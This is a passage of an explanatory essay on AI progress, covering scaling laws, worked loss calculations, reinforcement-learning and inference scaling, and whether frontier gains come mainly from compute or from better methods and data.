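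Schaeffer and colleagues argue that all-or-nothing scoring can make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose a problem needs ten correct steps and earns a mark only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 11% of the problems (0.8^10). At 90% per step it solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%. When the researchers gave GPT-3 models partial credit on arithmetic problems, the scores rose smoothly instead of jumping.

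The choice of scoring rule doesn't explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks models stayed at chance until their error in predicting text fell below a threshold, even with a smoother scoring rule. And a customer who needs all ten steps of a task done correctly benefits greatly when the success rate rises from 35% to 90%, even if the underlying improvement is gradual.

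A jump therefore has to be defined on a stated scale. In the ten-step example, the number of finished problems may jump while reliability per step does not. The ECI removes part of this effect by giving a steep slope to benchmarks whose scores rise abruptly. Time horizons are affected more. If a model has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake in every ten minutes' worth of human work, its horizon is about 11.5 hours, and cutting that chance to 0.5% doubles the horizon to 23 hours. Equal multiples may also not be equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's old tasks and found that those between two and 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

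### Models trained for the test

Suppose Halden trains heavily on puzzles that resemble ARC-AGI, and its score there rises from 50% to 90%. Taken alone, that score implies a gain of more than ten ECI points. If its scores on a dozen other benchmarks don't change, the combined estimate should rise much less. The index is easier to inflate when a developer targets a whole family of benchmarks, such as all the popular programming tests. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ECI can overestimate models trained this way, and cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models target benchmarks more aggressively.

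Benchmark scores can mislead without any cheating. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt) distinguishes between training on a benchmark's actual questions and training on the kind of task it contains. The second is legitimate and may make the model more useful, but it distorts comparisons between models. Giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it removes some of the apparent superiority of newer models.

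A targeted gain can meet the definition as it stands, since it may be well above trend and well outside measurement error. To count as a jump in general ability, it must also appear on tasks the developer didn't train for. Results on such tasks are less impressive than the headline scores. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. *Our latest work* records that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work in November 2026, and that none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard it sets for an employee.

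## What scaling laws predict a larger training budget will buy

A new record-setting model usually differs from the last one in its data, methods and post-training as well as its compute, so its scores can't show how much the compute contributed. To better isolate the effect of compute, researchers train many small models with the same recipe, vary only their size and the amount of training text, and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the word "law" "should be read with care". The formula may not hold beyond the experiments it was fitted to.

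Scaling laws for pre-training usually predict loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. At each point in the text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a 14% chance would have a loss of 1.97.

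### Larger networks or more text

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Loss followed power laws, so each doubling of an input such as parameters or compute cut it by the same percentage. Doubling the parameters cut loss by 5%, given enough text. Ten times the compute, used as efficiently as possible, cut it by 11%, and this trend held across eight orders of magnitude of compute.

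Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most extra compute should go into larger networks. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should use 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as much text. Several developers then trained very large networks on comparatively little text, as DeepMind did with Gopher.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced this advice partly to a flaw in the experiments. Training normally adjusts the weights by smaller amounts as a run nears its end. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for shrinking these adjustments in every run, and treated the loss partway through a long run as the result of a shorter one. At that point the adjustments were still large, so the loss was higher than a properly scheduled short run would have reached, which distorted the comparison between size and data. When Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of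 each run, across more than 400 models, they found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a developer should use about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens.

They summarised their results in a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of pre-training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
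- E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because nobody can know exactly how a sentence will continue.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from using a network of limited size. A sets how large this term is, and α how quickly it shrinks as the network grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text, with B and β playing the same roles.

The last two terms make up the reducible loss, which is the only part that more compute can remove.

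### A worked example

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published for this formula were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had shifted the data term by about 13%. The original constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20. The refitted constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658, and they imply about 20.

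The table applies them to a model of Chinchilla's size, then to one with ten times the compute, split equally between size and data.

| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 221 billion parameters, 4.4 trillion tokens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.9 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 10 times |
| Loss of an ideal predictor | 1.817 | 1.817 | none |
| Loss from limited size | 0.081 | 0.055 | −33% |
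| Loss from limited data | 0.075 | 0.049 | −34% |
| Reducible loss | 0.157 | 0.104 | −34% |
| Total loss | 1.974 | 1.921 | −2.7% |

(Some figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

Ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss but less than 3% of the total, partly because only 8% of the loss was reducible. The typical probability the model assigns to the right token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%.

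Returns also diminish. Another tenfold increase would again remove a third of the reducible loss, but only 0.035, compared with 0.053 the first time. Halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and all of it goes into pre-training, reaching that level would take about two and a half years. With costs rising 3.5-fold a year, a training run at the end of that period would cost roughly 20 times as much as one at the start.

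The result doesn't depend much on which constants are used. With Hoffmann's original unrounded constants, the reducible loss falls by 30% and the total loss by 3.5%. Another refit, in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), is based on runs below 10^21 FLOP and gives 36% and 2.1%. The estimates of how much reducible loss remains differ much more. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it is 0.227 with the original constants and 0.117 with the newest.

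### Extrapolating beyond the experiments

The larger model in the example is about 14 times the size of the largest models behind the formula. Extrapolating this far is risky, even when the formula fits the experiments well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted Hoffmann's formula in the standard way to each of four sets of published experiments. They then searched for other constants that fitted the same data at least as well, and compared the predictions at 300 times the largest compute in the data. Depending on the set, the most pessimistic fit predicted that reaching a given loss would take 14 to 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic fit did.

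Part of this spread came from fitting programs that had missed the best solution, but better fitting doesn't always solve the problem. On an artificial dataset, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits within 1% of the best possible score that still differed by a factor of 75.

These factors are so large because the curve is nearly flat. A small error in predicted loss therefore corresponds to a large error in the compute needed to reach it. In the worked example, a 1% error in the larger model's predicted loss is equivalent to about a threefold error in compute.

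*Skaling* (2026) uses a different formula, which combines Hoffmann's exponents with the way Kaplan's formula links model size and data. On one large dataset, it cut the error by about two-thirds when extrapolating to larger models and by more than half when extrapolating to more text. For the farthest extrapolations on the same data, it was hardly better than Hoffmann's formula.

### When text runs short

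The calculation assumed the developer could find another three trillion tokens of equally good text. If the developer had only the original 1.4 trillion, the data term would stay at 0.075 however large the network became. Unlimited compute used only to enlarge the network could then remove at most 52% of the reducible loss, less than the 56% that a balanced hundredfold increase in compute would remove.

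In practice, a developer can train on the same text several times or generate new text from it. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) converts each repeated or generated token into an equivalent amount of fresh text. If a repeated token were worth half a fresh one, the 4.4 trillion tokens in the example would count as 2.9 trillion, and ten times the compute would remove 28% of the reducible loss instead of 34%. This reduction is modest for one tenfold increase but would grow with further increases, especially if the model learned less from each extra pass over the text.

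### From lower loss to better scores

Customers pay for answers and finished work, so a scaling law for loss is useful to a developer only if lower loss makes the model better at tasks, which it often does. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on the same data to the same pre-training loss have similar capabilities, even if they differ in size and architecture.

Comparisons between models trained on different data are less reliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on two collections of web text. On one question-answering test, the collection that seemed better depended on whether the researchers measured loss on ordinary web pages or on computer code.

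Performance on a single task can also be unpredictable. When Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly or got worse. But some of this irregularity depends on the experiment. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models in that study covered too narrow a range of losses. It showed a clearer trend in another study with a wider range. The 39% is therefore not a general success rate for scaling laws.

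Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got better predictions by leaving out loss altogether. They ran 130 experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and predicted scores on twelve benchmarks directly from training compute:

−ln(Q) = a/C^c

Q is the share of correct answers (adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests), C is training compute, and a and c are constants for each benchmark. If ten times the compute cuts −log Q by a third, a score of 10% would rise to 22%, one of 50% to 63%, and one of 90% to only 93%.

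Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and tested it on runs up to 6.7 times as large. Its predictions were off by two percentage points on average, but by nearly six on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They also tried the usual two-step method, which predicts loss from compute and then the score from the loss. Mistakes in the first step carried over into the second, so this method's average error was more than four points, while the direct formula's was 1.5 in the same comparison.

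These results conflict less with those of Lourie and colleagues than they seem to. The Apple researchers used popular benchmarks and one training recipe, and they excluded scores close to chance from the fit. Models they trained only on a collection of web text stayed at chance on programming and mathematics. A factor of 6.7 is little more than a year of growth in frontier training compute, so the test provides little evidence about longer forecasts.

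Some researchers have stopped using a fixed formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict how a model's scores will develop, which reduced the average error on 66 tasks from 3.6 to 2.0 percentage points. All these methods mainly describe models before post-training. Post-training can shift scores substantially without any change in pre-training compute, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out.

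### What reinforcement learning adds

Researchers usually measure progress in reinforcement learning by the share of problems a model solves. This can't exceed 100%, and in practice it often levels off much earlier. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore used an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

R is the share of problems solved after C units of compute, R₀ is the share at the start, and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and s sets how steeply the curve rises.

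If a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with s = 1, it solves 24% of the problems at a tenth of C_mid, 40% at C_mid, 56% at ten times C_mid and 59.6% at a hundred times C_mid. The first two tenfold increases in compute add about 16 points each, and the last adds about three. A developer that knows only how much compute it will add can't tell which of these gains to expect.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test the curve, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour. Their longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first half of that run, and the second half followed the prediction closely. The Chinese company DeepSeek also used 100,000 GPU-hours, on an older type of chip, for the reinforcement learning of its R1-Zero model, which was under 4% of the model's pre-training compute.

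More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Larger models, larger batches of problems, longer reasoning and a better rule for turning rewards into changes to the weights also raised it. Other choices mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. For example, training went faster when the chips producing answers didn't have to wait for those updating the weights.

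The distinction isn't always clear. When the researchers undid one choice at a time from their finished recipe, the ceiling hardly changed, even for choices that had raised it earlier. Repeated runs of the same recipe also gave ceilings that varied by about two percentage points, so small differences between recipes may be noise.

A short run may not reveal the ceiling, because the middle of an S-curve looks like a straight line when compute is on a logarithmic scale. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both shapes to the first 200 steps of two runs and found them almost indistinguishable. When they continued the runs to nearly twice the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming began to level off. Predictions were good for mathematics but less reliable for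 programming and planning. Khatri and colleagues had fitted their curve to problems from the same collection as the training problems, which is an easier test.

Training on mathematics also doesn't guarantee gains elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model got better and the other got worse. For AI agents, the variety of training environments may matter more than the number of practice attempts. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates that one Llama model has a scaling exponent of 0.36 for environments and 0.09 for attempts. Environments had the larger exponent in all 21 settings tested. A developer short of good environments faces a data limit much like the one in pre-training.

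The results of reinforcement learning also depend on the model it starts from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* studied this with small models that learned chess from human games and then practised on puzzles. Lower pre-training loss predicted better results after reinforcement learning, and models that had seen more games improved faster. For the smallest model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. A billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed similar links between pre-training and later gains. But these experiments used millions of times less compute than a frontier run, so the exact percentages are unlikely to carry over.

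### More computation for each answer

Besides letting a model reason for longer, a developer can have it make several attempts at each problem. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the model has a 40% chance of solving the problem at least once in ten attempts and a 99% chance in a hundred.

Scores on a whole benchmark rise more slowly, because some problems are far harder than others. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem in one half of a test and a 0.1% chance in the other half, it would solve 10% of the problems with one attempt each, 45% with ten and 55% with a hundred. By then it would have solved nearly all the easier problems and few of the hard ones. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) links the power laws that researchers find for repeated attempts to this kind of uneven difficulty.

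Cheng and colleagues saw the same effect on BoxNet, a planning task. Their base model solved 3.8% of the problems on the first attempt and 34% within 1,024 attempts. If every problem had been equally hard, that many attempts would have solved almost all of them. Reinforcement learning raised the two figures to 9.9% and 51%. In mathematics, though, it more often raised the success rate on the first attempt and lowered the rate over many attempts. One reason may be that the trained model tries fewer approaches, an average of 2.7 per problem in one sample, compared with 3.2 before training. Some of the gain from reinforcement learning is thus ability that the base model could already have shown through repeated attempts, at a much higher cost per answer.

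These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt is right. That is realistic for code that a developer can test automatically, but a lawyer who receives a thousand draft contracts still has to find the good one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that gains from extra inference depend on the task and on the method used to search for or check answers.

When answers are easy to check, more inference compute can partly make up for a smaller model. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites experiments in which small models beat much larger ones given the same inference compute. But training still matters. Krajewski and colleagues found that extra attempts at programming problems helped more when the model had been trained with more compute.

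Heavy use of inference also changes how a developer should spend its training budget. Hoffmann's rule gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute but leaves out the cost of using the model afterwards. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that developers who plan to sample many answers should train smaller models on more text. In the worked example, halving the network to 35 billion parameters and doubling the text to 2.8 trillion tokens leaves training compute unchanged and raises the loss by only 0.3%. The developer can then make twice as many attempts for the same money.

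Training uses compute once, while extra inference uses more compute for every answer. If each attempt at an answer takes 10,000 tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, ten attempts with the 70-billion-parameter model need about 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP, and one attempt with the 221-billion-parameter model needs 4.4 × 10^15. If both approaches gave equally good answers, the larger model would make up for its extra training compute after about 550 million answers.

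## How much of frontier progress compute explains

Scaling laws describe how much models improve with extra compute when nothing else changes, but developers improve their methods and data at the same time. It matters commercially how much progress comes from compute, methods and data, because anyone with enough money can buy compute, but a developer has to discover or copy better methods.

### Effective compute

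Researchers put compute and methods on one scale by asking how much compute a better method saves. If a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute, its algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by the researcher Anson Ho, combines the two:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

A developer with five times last year's compute and three times last year's algorithmic efficiency has 15 times the effective compute. Its model should do about as well as one trained with last year's methods on 15 times the FLOP. Despite the name, algorithmic efficiency includes gains from better training data.

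Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. In this example, compute's share is log 5 ÷ log 15, or 59%. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of efficiency gain, holding growth in training compute at fivefold a year.

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 70% |
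| 3-fold | 15-fold | 59% |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 41% |
| 50-fold | 250-fold | 29% |

The best-known published estimate is that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year. Ho guesses tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold, so compute's share of progress could be between 70% and 29%. The error bars on the published estimates he collected are even wider, from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

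### Splitting the gains with a regression

The threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from Hoffmann's formula, in which loss falls as the number of parameters N and training tokens D grow, and replaced both with "effective" quantities that also grow with the calendar:

N_eff = N × e^(a × years) and D_eff = D × e^(b × years)

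Comparing models of different sizes from the same year shows the effect of scale, while comparing models of the same size from different years shows the effect of better methods, which the formula captures in a and b. The regression needs many comparisons of both kinds. If every developer had increased its compute at the same steady rate, no statistical method could separate the effect of compute from the effect of time.

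The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly five to 14 months. Over the whole period, efficiency rose about 22,000-fold, but training compute contributed more because it rose roughly 10-million-fold. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* reports that software's share of the credit was between 5% and 40% when calculated with Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added.

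One weak point in the estimate is its assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. According to Epoch AI, the economist Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

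The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same fraction of compute in a small run as in a large one. Suppose Halden adopts a network design that cuts the required compute to a half at 10^23 FLOP, a quarter at 10^24 and an eighth at 10^25. It then makes no further algorithmic improvements for two years, while its training runs grow tenfold each year. An analyst who compares each new model with the old design will find that efficiency doubles every year. A regression on calendar time would record this as steady algorithmic progress, although Halden changed its design only once and the later gains came from larger training runs.

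Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that most of the measured progress happened in roughly this way. They first took a small modern model, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so together they reduced compute 7.9-fold compared with the older design, rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the individual gains.

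The researchers then compared two designs at a range of sizes. The LSTM, a standard design before 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The Transformer, on which nearly all current language models are based, can look back at every earlier token directly. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a lower one, it needed 29 times as much. Extending these trends to the training budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gain since the LSTM to three sources:

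- The move to Transformers saved a factor of 352.
- Replacing Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between parameters and text with Hoffmann's saved a factor of 3.7.
- Everything else they counted saved a factor of 2.6.

Together these give a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, and both grow with compute. The older estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times the total, and better data or improvements the study didn't cover could explain the difference.

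The figure of 352 calls for caution because, as Ho points out, the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates a trend across five orders of magnitude. The first two items still accounted for the majority when the researchers varied the difference between the two scaling exponents by 25% either way. But few people have tried to scale up LSTMs well, and a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap. The experiments also used the same training data throughout.

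If the argument is right, a rate of algorithmic progress means little without a stated starting point. A series of ever larger modern Transformers gains about 63% in efficiency a year when measured against the LSTM, but only a one-off doubling when measured against an ordinary Transformer. The shares in the first table also become ambiguous, because the 352-fold saving required both the new design and enough compute to exploit it, and no formula can attribute the saving to one or the other.

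### The case for compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, allowed developers to differ in skill. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and fitted

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

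The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, so a gain from 50% to 60% is about the same size as one from 90% to 93%. The period term covers methods that spread across the industry, the developer term covers lasting differences in skill between developers, and the remainder is specific to the individual model.

For a model that scores 50%, ten times the compute adds 0.79 to its log-odds and raises the score to 69%. With compute fixed, switching from the shared methods of early 2023 to those of late 2024 adds 0.69 and raises the score to 67%. The newer methods therefore had the same effect as 10^(0.69 ÷ 0.79), or about 7.5, times the compute. All of that gain had arrived by the period from late 2023 to mid-2024.

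A factor of 7.5 is small compared with the growth in compute at the frontier. The best model at the start of the data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2% after an adjustment for guessing. The best at the end was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6% and used 5,000 times as much compute, according to this dataset. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute.

That result depends on a doubtful figure for GPT-4.5's training compute. The dataset puts it at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times the largest training run in Epoch AI's published figures. The next table divides the gain from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 as published, then with a tenth of the compute for GPT-4.5. The last column keeps the lower figure and uses the coefficients the researchers estimated from major developers' larger models alone, where ten times the compute added only 0.47.

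| Source of the gain in log-odds | As published | GPT-4.5 at 4 × 10^26 FLOP | Same, with the large-model fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | +2.1 | +1.3 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Total | +2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |

(Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

Compute's contribution falls from more than the whole gain to 84%, then to about half. The estimate in the last column may be too low, since refitting the regression with less compute for GPT-4.5 would probably steepen the slope. Compute is still the largest item in every column. Mertens and colleagues also found it dominant when they dropped every model whose compute figure came from the same source of rough estimates.

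The study's larger limitation is that it leaves out reasoning models, because the data didn't capture the compute they use while answering. Adding ten of them made frontier progress appear less dependent on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. One could argue that reasoning models also improved through more compute, but at a different stage of training. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) attributes the major recent gains to the growth in compute for reinforcement learning.

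### The case for methods and data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment rather than a regression. They took one published model recipe and one public collection of training text from each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Based on scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, newer text reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12.0 over the six years, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

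Most of the text in these collections came from the same crawl of the web, but the selection improved. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, kept pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, about nine billion tokens. The 2025 collection started from a far larger scrape and used a trained classifier to pick the text most likely to improve a model.

Changing both together cut the compute needed 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total, well short of the 44-fold that multiplying the two factors would give. The yearly rate is also well below Ho's threefold. Patel and Han offer several reasons, including that some improvements only help in larger runs. Small models benefit more from carefully selected text because they have little room for useless text. And a new design may be valuable mainly because it keeps a huge training run from breaking down, a benefit that can't show up in a test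 at 10^19 FLOP, about a 50-millionth of the compute in Grok 4's run.

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, also argues that some of what counts as efficiency is a better match between the training data and the test. Alibaba's Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Llama 2 could probably answer more questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark measures that.

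Progress since GPT-4 is the evidence hardest to reconcile with the view that compute explains most frontier gains. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The models with the largest training runs, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly beat their competitors. Yet the best ECI score rose by about 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

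Methods look even more powerful when the goal is to match an existing model. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about two years among major developers, and 8,000-fold when small developers are included. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* reports that required compute fell 44-fold per year in one version of its analysis.

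But a follower, unlike a leader, can train on a stronger model's answers, a technique known as distillation. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability, but it doesn't show that anyone could have first reached that ability with so little. The fastest estimates of efficiency gains are therefore weak evidence about progress at the frontier.

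### Compute buys methods, and success buys compute

Developers use compute to find better methods, a link that is lost when the two are treated as rival explanations for progress. Final training runs took only 10–23% of research compute spending at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, and much of the rest paid for experiments. Small experiments are often not enough to test an idea. Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A University of Chicago review of past advances, described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, found that the most important ones took large amounts of compute to develop and confirm. A regression that counts only the compute in the final run attributes the gains from these experiments entirely to methods.

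Good models also lead to more compute. A developer with a popular model earns more and attracts investors, so its next model gets a bigger budget. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. If Anthropic's researchers were better than most, its later models would combine high scores with high compute, and a simple regression would attribute the scores to compute. The developer term in Mertens and colleagues' formula removes any advantage that stays constant, but not one that grows.

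Developers also test many training methods at small scale and scale up the best ones, so the largest runs tend to use better than average methods. This again makes compute look more effective than it is. Random errors in the compute figures have the opposite effect, because random errors in an explanatory variable flatten its estimated slope.

Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* explains that Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's training compute from its benchmark performance when better information is missing. Using such an estimate to predict benchmark performance is partly circular.

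A clean test of the effect of compute would be to train a model using GPT-4's 2023 recipe with ten or a hundred times the compute and nothing else changed, but no developer has a commercial reason to pay for that.

### What individual models show

The next best evidence comes from models that differ sharply in compute. The compute estimates below for GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 come from Epoch AI or follow from its cost figures. Those for DeepSeek use the parameter and token counts the company published. All MMLU-Pro scores are adjusted for guessing.

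| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | MMLU-Pro 73% | Leaves out experiments |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | About 5% more chip time than V3 | MMLU-Pro 82% | Leaves out experiments |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 2–5 × 10^26 | MMLU-Pro 85% | Mertens and colleagues use 4 × 10^27 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10^26 | Similar to GPT-5 | Rests on vague company statements |
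| GPT-5 (August 2025) | About 10^26 | ECI 150 | OpenAI has not disclosed it |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | No estimate | ECI 174 | Compute unknown |

GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would predict, or slightly more, according to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. Some commentators had taken the model's lukewarm reception as proof that scaling had stopped working, and tmychow tested this by fitting a trend to Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models. These range from one billion to 405 billion parameters, and their methods hardly differed because they came out within eight months of each other.

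GPT-4.5 was disappointing relative to what other methods could achieve. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. OpenAI then focused on post-training for GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training with these techniques matches the performance from spending $200 million and $2 million without them.

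GPT-5 is the best single case for crediting frontier progress to better methods rather than more compute. Its final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but finding the recipe probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 had needed. OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI kept the model small partly because post-training a larger one would have required more experiments than it had time or chips for.

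xAI took the opposite approach with Grok 4. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as it had for Grok 3. A month later, GPT-5 performed about as well with a fifth of Grok 4's total compute. This gap is better explained by the two companies using different methods at the same time than by a month of industry progress, which would imply that efficiency grows by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, a year. A regression on time alone can't represent such differences between companies.

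It is also unclear how much of Grok 4's compute went to reinforcement learning. If xAI had split its chip time equally between pre-training and reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning had run at a third of pre-training's utilisation, it would have used only a quarter of the total FLOP.

DeepSeek's models show the contrast most clearly. On Mertens and colleagues' main slope, GPT-4.5's lead over V3 should take about eight times the compute, but GPT-4.5 used at least 60 times as much. R1, which reasons before it answers, scored within three percentage points of GPT-4.5 with less than 2% of GPT-4.5's training compute. These scores come from one multiple-choice exam, which may not capture differences that show up elsewhere, and scores so close to the maximum compress any lead. Even so, a compute gap this large should have produced a larger gap in scores.

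DeepSeek's estimate that V3 cost $5.6 million to train alarmed Nvidia's shareholders. In its technical report, DeepSeek calculated this figure by multiplying 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure excludes salaries and, as the report states, earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. If final runs took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at the companies Denain and Wu examined, the research and training compute for V3 would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. DeepSeek later put the cost of the extra training for R1 at $294,000, which excludes the cost of V3, the model it started from. Comparing $5.6 million with a competitor's annual research budget confuses one run with a whole programme, although even $58 million is about 1% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

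The models of late 2026 don't yet show how much of frontier progress comes from compute. In 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was gaining many more chips and post-training couldn't keep growing tenfold every four months. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 when it came out, 16 points above GPT-5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. There is no estimate of its training compute, so nobody outside OpenAI knows whether a larger run caused the gain.

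### If compute growth slowed

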